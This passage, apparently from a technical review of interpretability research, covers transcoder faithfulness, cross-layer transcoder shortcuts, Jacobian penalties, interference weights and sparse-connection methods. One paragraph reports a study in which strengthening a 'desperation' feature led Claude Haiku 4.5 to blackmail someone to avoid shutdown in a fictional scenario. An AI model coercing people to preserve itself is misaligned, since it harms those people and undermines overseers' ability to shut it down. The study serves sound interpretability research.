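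A low reconstruction error also does not determine which features a transcoder learns. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting some from the usual random initialisation and others with each encoder vector close to a neuron's. Both kinds reached the same loss, but 92% of features had encoders similar to a neuron's (a cosine similarity above 0.5) after starting near neurons, compared with 11% after starting at random. In the randomly started TopK transcoders, features that matched no neuron had a median similarity of 0.48 to their own starting directions, so what they detect depends partly on their random initialisation. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active features moved much further from where they began.

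### Perturbing both models

Testing faithfulness directly requires changing something inside the model and checking whether the replacement predicts the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this in three ways.

They first removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the original model's predictions changed. A feature's influence score, which counts all its paths to the output, predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

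They then compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the measured effect on the second feature of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly strong, but the test is lenient. It ignores signs, so it can't detect cases where the graph shows excitation and the real effect is inhibition. They also held the MLP outputs fixed in the removed feature's layer and the next two, so some of the agreement in those layers is true by construction, as in the Dallas experiments.

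The broadest test compares the original model with the local replacement model for a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at one token in both models and measured how the activations in each later layer changed. They perturbed it by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction, or altering a feature in an earlier layer. Altering an earlier feature is the closest of these to what the model normally encounters. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so the test doesn't cover effects that occur through changes in attention.

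One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, even the best rescaling of one leaves a squared error of $1-0.8^2=0.36$ times the other's squared length. The measured error is close to this minimum, so at this layer the responses differ mainly in direction rather than size.

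The disagreement then grows from layer to layer. Directions diverge gradually, but magnitudes can become very inaccurate, perhaps because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation scales fixed and the original does not. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones, even though they reconstruct activations more accurately. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. The PLTs' squared error was lower after one layer but grew somewhat faster in the largest models. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects over the next few layers than for its effects at the end of a long chain.

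Experiments such as replacing Texas with California to get "Sacramento" could succeed despite these results because the case studies were less demanding tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features, checked whether other groups rose or fell, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They also adjusted the strength of the intervention. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the feature that promotes the letter "A" had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG", and they had to intervene five times as strongly to see a clear effect.

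The predictions had mixed success in an experiment on the sum 36+59. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This would make sense if the model had used the 9 twice, since 9+9 ends in 8 and the tens digit comes from a separate path. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

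Individual features are harder to test than groups. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) tested public CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and found that most features had no effect when removed individually. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma and 255 in Llama. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the features. If so, a test that removes one feature at a time can miss features that matter together.

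Graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, according to an estimate on the Transformer Circuits Thread. That estimate measures the graphs' usefulness, not their faithfulness to the model. A satisfying graph can be wrong, and the share of faithful graphs could be higher or lower than a quarter.

### Replications

Another way to check the replacement is to use a task whose mechanism is already known. Earlier work on how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" had found neurons that suppress years before the one in the prompt and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT on the same model, with 589,824 features, an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. The study then drew a graph for the 1711 prompt, picked out its most influential features, and measured which years each feature promoted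 as the year in the prompt varied.

The features were relevant to the task, but their roles were less clear-cut than those of the neurons. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted years above 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the year in the prompt. For example, it would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature promoted small numbers, which works against the task, yet it ranked 14th of 137 in influence. The feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones also responded to "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

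These differences, like the features that respond only to years near 11, could mean that the CLT splits a general comparison into special cases. But Goodfire chose the features using one prompt, while the earlier study combined results from many prompts, which could filter out irrelevant units. The measurements also count only each feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through other features.

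The joint study by Lindsey and colleagues reports that several groups have reproduced many of Anthropic's findings in smaller models. For instance, researchers found features in Llama-3.2-1B that track where clauses end. In the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file", "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause, as it would be if the fragment continued with "was discarded". Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

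Other findings are harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether the models really use this mixture or whether the transcoder has split up a single rhyme feature. Replication doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because every group used the same kinds of dictionary, and these may all distort a model in the same way.

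### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can invent a mechanism even when it has enough features to learn the right one. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each input number is zero part of the time and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the features in the formula, two for each coordinate.

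Olah then repeats one input,

$$p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots),$$

so that it makes up a small share of the training data. At a share of 5%, the transcoder already learns an extra "datapoint feature", which adds

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants. With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, for example, the feature's activation on $p$ is $3-2=1$, so it produces the whole correct output by itself. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates shift so that they stay off on $p$. One active feature now does the work of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

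The original layer does not treat $p$ specially. If the first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three coordinates. The datapoint feature gives 0.9 for all three, because it depends only on their sum. An attribution graph for $p$ would show one feature that depends on three inputs and affects three outputs, instead of the layer's three separate connections. Dictionary Q in the earlier two-bit example has the same error. Olah's experiment also shows that training can produce this error even when exact copies of the layer's units are available.

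A transcoder learns such a feature only if the same input recurs in the training data and training penalises feature activity. When Olah varied the input's frequency and the penalty's strength, the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorised. A less frequent input can therefore still get its own feature if the penalty is strong enough.

Language models memorise some text, such as software licences. A datapoint feature for a licence might accurately describe the model, so a feature that responds to a single passage isn't necessarily invented.

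### Matching the Jacobian

The datapoint feature gives the right output on $p$, but it gives the wrong derivatives. For the first three coordinates, the Jacobians of the layer and of a transcoder that uses only the datapoint feature on $p$ are

$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
J_{\text{TC}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah therefore adds a penalty on $\|J_{\text{layer}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. Here the sum is 6, because each of the six off-diagonal entries contributes 1.

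Calculating full Jacobians throughout training would be very expensive. A random vector $v$ gives a cheap estimate. If its entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\|J_{\text{layer}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2=\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|J_{\text{layer}}v-J_{\text{TC}}v\big\|_2^2 .$$

Suppose each entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the example, two of the eight possible vectors give a squared length of 12 and the other six give 4, for an average of 6. Training can use a new random vector each time instead of the whole matrix.

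The penalty helps because a layer's Jacobian reflects its mechanism more directly than the individual weights do. Reordering a ReLU layer's neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the layer's computation or its Jacobian. The Jacobian is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output vector times its input vector, so comparing it across many inputs also shows which neurons are active together. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly off their true directions.

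A transcoder can learn spurious features that change its derivatives but hardly affect its output. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x-9.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x=1$, but its slope there is 10. An ordinary sparsity penalty depends on the size of the activation, so it barely penalises this feature. The tanh penalty reduces the problem because it comes closer to counting active features. Olah also suggests penalising each active feature by the product of the lengths of its input and output vectors, which would penalise steep features more heavily.

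A perfect match may not be desirable if the original layer uses superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is active, we expect the Jacobian to have one large singular value for what the feature does and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten singular values would also reproduce side effects of the overlap. Olah therefore recommends aiming for a closer match but not a perfect one.

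This makes measurements on real models hard to interpret. Transcoders match the Jacobians of real MLPs poorly, and mixtures of linear transforms (MOLTs) do better, but nobody knows how much of the remaining gap comes from superposition. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and tests the penalty only in the toy model. (Penalties that make a Jacobian sparse have a different aim, which is to reduce the number of connections between features.)

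### How cross-layer transcoders can skip a step

CLTs can also go wrong by turning a computation with several steps into one with a single step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The four inputs take the values +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons,

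$$\begin{aligned}e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),&f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),&h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),\end{aligned}$$

and the second has one,

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ equals 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. So $e+f+g+h$ reaches 2, making $i=1$, only when both XORs are true. The correct circuit is known exactly because the researchers set these weights by hand and each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

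They trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four handled cases in which one of the XORs is false. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A set of PLTs trained on the same network recovered the second step, and its second-layer features read only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

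The difference appears when we interfere with the intermediate step. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the original network has $e=g=1$ and $i=1$. If we erase $e$ before the second layer uses it, the sum falls to 1 and $i$ becomes 0. In the CLT, $i$ comes directly from a feature of the original inputs, so the CLT predicts that $i$ stays at 1.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut for the same reason that it encourages a CLT to merge a chain of near-identical features. Once a feature is active, having it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. The usual penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, that length is $\sqrt N$, whereas a separate feature for each layer gives a total of $N$. For four layers, the totals are 2 and 4. The tanh function further reduces the difference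 between writing to one layer and writing to four, and a TopK CLT doesn't penalise decoder length.

A lookup table usually needs more features than a calculation in stages, but the penalty applies only to active features, so a large dictionary can hold many special cases with little added penalty. Some first-layer features must be active anyway to reconstruct that layer's output, and they can also do the later layers' computation.

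Merging is reasonable when later layers only reinforce a feature that an earlier layer wrote, but it hides a step when a later layer reads one feature and computes a different one. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers propose cutting the connection between the layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive the cut if the later layer only reinforces the feature, and break if the later layer depends on the intermediate result.

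### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs move computation forward in this way, their early layers should have unusually many active features (a high L0). To check this, the researchers trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, L0 in layer 0 was often more than three times that in later layers. In the PLTs, which they also trained jointly across all layers, L0 was similar in every layer.

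They then built graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT and with the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) from Google's Gemma Scope, and added up the positive edges by the layer where each one starts. With PLTs, the total grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

Both results fit the theory, but legitimate merging of repeated features would have similar effects. If a feature appears in layer 0 and ten later layers repeat it, a CLT should count it once, in layer 0, and give it all the edges. The researchers acknowledge that a feature that really persists across ten layers can look identical to a shortcut that skips them.

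A third piece of evidence has the same ambiguity. In two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the less a feature's encoder resembled any single neuron's, the more of its output went to later layers (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They see this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers do not reflect the model's own computation. But a feature that correctly combines what neurons in several layers compute would probably not resemble a single neuron either.

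After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". The PLT graph contains one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The second group is not specific to licences. It was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing the second group at moderate strength changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

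In the CLT graph, the researchers found no counterpart to the verb features, and the "sell" features connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1. A reader would conclude from the CLT graph that the model had simply memorised the text, but from the PLT graph that it relies heavily on general grammar and adds a correction from memory. The steering results favour the second account because they show that the model can use the verb features, but they don't show how much those features contribute to the memorised answer.

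One critic objected that the case study shows only that one CLT missed one feature from the middle layers. The researchers replied that the loss function encourages CLTs to miss such features, and that they were working on more cases. They also accept that they can't tell which graph is correct, because no one knows the true circuit. The model might use a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate step in the PLT graph would not exist in the model.

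They propose several remedies. One is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also greatly reduce the compute needed to train CLTs. The one they consider most promising is to sum the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that the length used in the penalty grows as about $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$ when a feature writes to $N$ layers. Someone who had tried a version of this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers, and a wider range of decoder lengths that made the penalty harder to tune. The effect may have been weak because the tanh function has already levelled off for clearly active features, so a greater length adds little to the penalty. The same person suggested an additional penalty on decoder length, which would avoid this.

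### What a faithful explanation should predict

The Boolean network also led to a disagreement about what faithfulness should mean. One critic asked why it matters that the CLT misses the second layer, since a single layer can compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) correctly. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant for showing how the model solved the task, not for reconstruction, and that the model used two steps.

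Another critic wanted evidence that the CLT fails on inputs other than +1 and −1, and wanted to know whether PLTs do better there. This critic thought an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers thought the test worthwhile but argued that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. A description of the first program would not explain how the second works, even though both always give the same answers.

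Both positions are reasonable for different uses. A one-step account that holds up on new inputs is good enough for predicting a model's answers, but not for blocking an intermediate step or checking that the model calculated a result instead of recalling it. Erasing $e$ in the Boolean network reveals the CLT's error, even though the CLT is right about all 16 outputs. This would be a failure under Ameisen and colleagues' definition, which compares how two models respond to changes inside them, but under the critic's definition it would be a failure only if the CLT also went wrong on new inputs.

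An explanation can also be faithful without being simple. Olah treats these as separate requirements and considers faithfulness more important. If a transcoder uses many features to approximate a single multidimensional one, the resulting explanation is harder to read but may still be faithful.

Addition is a difficult case. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues take this difference as a sign that transcoders preserve information but lose its geometry. Ameisen and colleagues think the two descriptions partly match, since some of their features look like the waves that a helix would produce. Other features do not fit the helix, such as one for numbers beginning with 95.

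Evidence from Llama-3.1-8B suggests that at least some arithmetic features are real. Earlier work had traced addition in this model to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found close copies of these neurons among the features of three public transcoders, and removing the contributions of those features reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features resembled the neurons less closely and had weaker effects, and they consider these features artefacts of training. An attribution graph can contain both the close copies and the artefacts.

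## Training for few connections between features

SAEs and transcoders learn their features first, and researchers look for the connections afterwards. The usual training objectives don't limit how many earlier features a later feature depends on. Pruning makes an attribution graph small enough to read, but it works on one prompt at a time, and the graph for another prompt may keep different edges. A general account of a model needs connections that are few and the same on every prompt.

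### Interference weights

Virtual weights for the direct path through the residual stream are the natural candidates for measuring connections between features because they don't depend on the prompt. But in superposition, almost every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, even unrelated pairs.

Suppose a model writes a feature for French text along the direction (1, 0) and a feature for chess along (0.6, 0.8). A later layer detects each feature with a vector in the same direction and a bias of −0.6. The virtual weight from each feature to its own detector is 1, and the weight to the other detector is 0.6. On an English text about chess, the chess detector has an activation of $1-0.6=0.4$ and the French detector stays at 0. The weight of 0.6 from the chess feature to the French detector has no effect here because the bias cancels it. On a French text about chess, the same weight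 raises the French detector from 0.4 to 1, which serves no purpose. It is an interference weight, which exists only because the two directions overlap.

Such weights can easily outnumber the useful ones. When a network stores five features of equal length in a pentagon, five virtual weights connect a feature to itself, and 20 weights with strengths of about 0.31 or −0.81 connect different features.

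In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give two possible definitions of interference. The first treats the weights the model would have without superposition as real, and any difference from them as interference. The second counts a virtual weight as real if removing it raises the loss, and as interference otherwise. They trained small networks to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions and compared two that started from different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

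In that network, the real weights are larger than most of the others, so a simple size cut-off would nearly separate them. Olah and colleagues built a harder case, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the network has to compute a sparse random matrix instead of copying its input. There, real and interference weights overlapped in size. Both definitions also take too much computation for a large model, because a dictionary of 10 million features has about 100 trillion pairs. Measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average attribution, looked much more promising when the researchers scored them by how much of the benefit to the loss they captured, rather than by how many real weights they found. The researchers describe all of this as very preliminary.

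### Interference in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and computed all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

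They scored each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For example, the token "IN" appears near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest direct virtual weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

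Some large weights are informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters, and they are helpful. But helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, and large weights can also hide the mechanism by cancelling. For example, a feature that is active on line breaks in code gets its largest positive inputs from token positions, which suggests that it depends on position in the text. But those inputs reach the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel.

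Effectiveness is a better guide to which weights can be removed. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats (the unit of the log-probability loss), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. In each group of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Even so, 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, far more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. Better scores probably won't solve this, because in a random sample about 48% of the weights were helpful on average. But Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% supply 99%. They suspect that the choice of features is the main obstacle, since the same computation can be dense in one set of features and sparse in another. If they are right, researchers need to consider connections while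 learning the features.

### Reading global weights with help from data

Some global weights are already readable. One technique scales the virtual weight $V_{s\to t}$ from feature $s$ to feature $t$ by how strongly the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{s\to t}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{s\to t}.$$

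The fraction is the average activation of $s$, with more weight on inputs where $t$ is strongly active. A virtual weight of 2 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.5 if the source's average activation is 10 when the target is active.

For a CLT feature that promotes the names of games, ranking by TWERA moved many unrelated connections down the list. But as the example shows, it can also move connections with very small weights to the top, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that TWERA therefore depends on the dataset and isn't reliable as a purely weight-based method. TWERA also misses inhibition. If one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero.

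Restricting the analysis to a narrow task works better. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense without correction. Features that detect one of the two numbers feed the lookup-table features, which feed features for properties of the sum. For example, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 receives input from lookup features for both 6+9 and 7+8. An attribution graph for 36+59 shows only the input from 6+9, while the global weights show both.

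Addition is an unusually favourable case. In the smaller 18-layer model, only 2,931 features are prominent on these prompts, so there are fewer than 9 million pairs to consider instead of 100 trillion. Researchers can also plot a feature's activity on every possible sum, which shows exactly what it detects within the task. From ordinary text examples alone, they had thought that the lookup feature for 6+9 detected any sum ending in 5. No comparable test exists for features about refusal or deception.

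Global connections can also help identify what a feature does. In a May 2026 update from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner study two CLT features that are active on the word "green" and promote similar tokens. When the model is asked "What is the color of grass?", inhibiting the first feature changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. Their strongest downstream connections by TWERA explain the difference. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second connects to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. When the model is asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

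They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have changed the answer. The score below is 0 if it ranked the right feature first and 1 if it ranked it last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
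|---|---|
| Text that activates it most strongly | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text, plus its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but the right feature was still often ranked far from the top, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also tried the idea on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Only one candidate had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only candidate that led the model to blackmail when strengthened.

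### Penalising overlap or matching the output

The simplest way to reduce interference during training is to push feature directions apart. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains a TopK SAE with an extra penalty on the squared dot products between its decoder directions. However, 16,000 unit-length directions in 2,000 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least about 0.02. At that overlap, 100 active features with random signs would together contribute about 0.2 to the readout of an unrelated feature. If the model's own directions overlap, the penalty also pushes the dictionary away from them. The penalty makes features easier to change one at a time, but it doesn't measure the number of connections through a layer.

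Other objectives train features for their effect on the model's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) inserts the SAE's output into the model during training and minimises the KL divergence, which measures how far the resulting next-token probabilities are from the original ones. An ordinary SAE uses features to represent anything that varies in the activations, even if it has no effect on later layers. The end-to-end version preserved more of the model's performance with fewer features, both in total and on each input, and its features were no less interpretable.

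Training a dictionary to reproduce the model's output accurately, instead of its activations, improves the sparsity of the features. However, the training objective has no term for connections between features, and a dictionary can reproduce the output without being faithful to how the model computes it. Gradient-aware SAEs, another proposal from 2024, use derivatives when choosing which features to keep active, so the choice depends on a feature's effect on the model as well as its activation. They don't limit the number of connections either.

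The more recent *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes a transcoder that reads the hidden state at one layer and predicts the state at the next, instead of reconstructing the current one. The prediction uses only the transcoder's $K$ most active features, and the model's remaining layers, which stay frozen, turn it into next-token probabilities. This makes each feature's effect on the output easy to measure, but it doesn't limit how many inputs a feature can have.

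### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) directly targets the connections between features. Its method looks for a new set of coordinates for each layer, with no more coordinates than the layer has dimensions. It first finds the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions in which they vary most. It then drops the components with almost no variance and rescales the rest to equal variance.

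It then works backwards from the output. At each layer, it computes the Jacobian from that layer to the next on every data point, stacks these matrices and takes the singular vectors of the stack. It drops directions that have no effect on the next layer and scales the others by the size of their effect. This choice gives the sparsest possible connections for a single data point, but it is only a reasonable guess for a whole dataset.

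To measure sparsity, Bushnaq and colleagues ranked the edges by their integrated gradients and removed as many as they could, weakest first, without harming the model's performance. They compared the result with that from using principal components alone.

- In five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new basis always needed fewer edges across the attention layer. Across the MLP it needed fewer in only three of the five.
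- In small image classifiers, it needed fewer edges at every layer. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough. The basis also isolated a single direction that separates animals from vehicles almost as well as the model does.
- In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in either basis while keeping the increase in loss below 0.1. The new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage.

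The GPT-2 features were hard to interpret, apart from a few that track a token's position, and the edges through attention and MLP layers remained dense. The likely reason is that the method assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions, which the researchers chose to test. If a language model uses superposition, no rotation of the existing dimensions can separate its features. The method meets the requirement that attributions add up, because integrated gradients are complete, but in language models it produces neither sparse features nor sparse connections.

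### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

SAEs remove the limit on the number of features. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues add a penalty on the derivatives between the features of two SAEs, one for an MLP's input $x$ and one for its output $y$. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the two sets of feature activations, the loss is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}} .$$

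Both SAEs keep only their $k$ most active features, so with $\lambda=0$ they are two ordinary TopK SAEs. Fixing every decoder vector at unit length stops the SAEs from lowering the new penalty just by rescaling their activations.

With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the Jacobian has about a trillion entries. Counting only pairs of active features leaves 1,024 per token for $k=32$, or about a million for the batch. Three matrix multiplications compute these entries for a GPT-2-style MLP, so training doesn't need a backward pass for every feature. In a test on Pythia-70M, training the pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE.

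The main experiments used Pythia-410M, with $k=32$ and 300 million training tokens. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries. At $\lambda=0.5$, the SAEs preserved Pythia's performance almost as well as ordinary ones, and a language model scored about the same at describing their features. Higher values of $\lambda$ made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE.

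Farnik and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of the model with random weights. The trained model's Jacobians were sparser than the random model's, with or without the penalty, and the penalty increased their sparsity more. This is a useful control because earlier work had found that ordinary SAEs get similar interpretability scores on random and trained transformers. The result suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned, but it does not show that the model relies on each connection.

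A derivative describes only small changes, so the researchers tested a larger one by lowering one input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5) and recalculating the output features. In 97.7% of the pairs, the Jacobian predicted the size of the change almost exactly. Part of this agreement is expected, since most entries are near zero and most pairs are unconnected. In a similar test on Pythia-70M, the Jacobian missed a connection in about 2% of pairs, or roughly 20 of the 1,024 pairs per token. In these pairs, the derivative was near zero but the output feature changed a lot, usually because it jumped to zero.

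The method therefore meets the requirements for few active features and few strong connections, and over one MLP it mostly predicts the effect of changing one feature. It trains for few connections on each token, but these can differ between tokens. It doesn't cover attention, and the original version handles only one older type of MLP.

Training with the penalty may also produce the wrong features. In the two-bit example, if the input dictionary has one feature per bit, the penalty is lower for one output feature per bit than for one per combination. If the input dictionary also has one feature per combination, each output feature depends on a single input feature, and this difference disappears.

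### Measuring whether connections became sparser

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing such methods. It ranks the connections between two SAEs by integrated gradients, keeps only the strongest $n$, and measures how much the model's predictions change. The score is the area under the curve of this change plotted against $n$. A lower score means that fewer connections preserve the model's behaviour, although better reconstruction also lowers it.

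On a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, the total score across layers was 8.5% better for Jacobian SAEs than for ordinary TopK SAEs. The advantage came from the two middle layers, where the scores improved by 24.5% and 9.6%. The last layer was 14% worse, and the first was much worse in percentage terms, though its scores were very small. The penalty thus reduces the Jacobian more reliably than it reduces the number of connections needed to preserve behaviour. Jacobian SAEs could not be trained effectively across a whole transformer block, which includes attention.

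Fillingham and colleagues propose "Staircase SAEs", in which the SAE at each layer contains all the features of the earlier SAEs plus a new set of its own. The layers share encoder and decoder weights but have separate biases, so each SAE can switch off unneeded features. A feature that persists through the residual stream can then keep the same direction at every layer. Between 55% and 75% of the active features at a given layer came from earlier sets.

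The results across whole transformer blocks depend heavily on how connections are counted. The relative score divides the area by the number of possible connections, which is much larger for a staircase.

| Block | Possible connections, compared with ordinary SAEs | Improvement in area | Improvement in relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 7% | 53% |
| 1 | 6 times | −65% | 73% |
| 2 | 12 times | −107% | 83% |
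| 3 | 20 times | −126% | 89% |

Overall, the relative score improved by 63%, while the area became 29% worse. A staircase with exactly the same curve as an ordinary SAE would improve the relative score by 50 to 95% just because its dictionaries are larger. The area is the fairer measure for someone who has to read the circuit, and by that measure the staircase usually needs more connections. Across the MLP alone, however, the total area improved by 19%. The reported 38.7% improvement for GPT-2 small is in the relative score, so it could also come from larger dictionaries.

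Staircase SAEs may still be easier to read, because an edge from a feature to itself at the next layer needs no new interpretation. In a blind comparison on GPT-2 small, people preferred individual staircase features about as often as ordinary ones (342 times against 348).

### Connections that are exactly zero

A Jacobian penalty makes most connections weak, so a researcher still has to choose where to cut them off. One researcher avoided the cut-off in 2025 by training sparsely connected CLTs, in which most virtual weights are exactly zero. The system has a CLT for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs. Each virtual weight has a mask $M$ that is either 0 or 1, and the activations of a dictionary $d$ depend on those of the earlier dictionaries $u$ through

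$$\tilde F_d=\sigma\Big(\sum_u (M_{ud}\odot V_{ud})\,\tilde F_u\Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and $\sigma$ keeps only the most active features. (The formula omits biases and attention weights.) The mask doesn't depend on the input, so two features are either always connected or never connected.

Training runs the dictionaries twice on each batch. An ordinary pass reads the original model's activations at every layer, and a masked pass builds each layer from the connected features in earlier layers. The loss has a reconstruction term for each pass, a term that ties the masked pass to the ordinary one, and a penalty on the number of open connections. The ordinary pass is included partly because the masked pass could otherwise learn to produce the right activations through different steps than the model uses.

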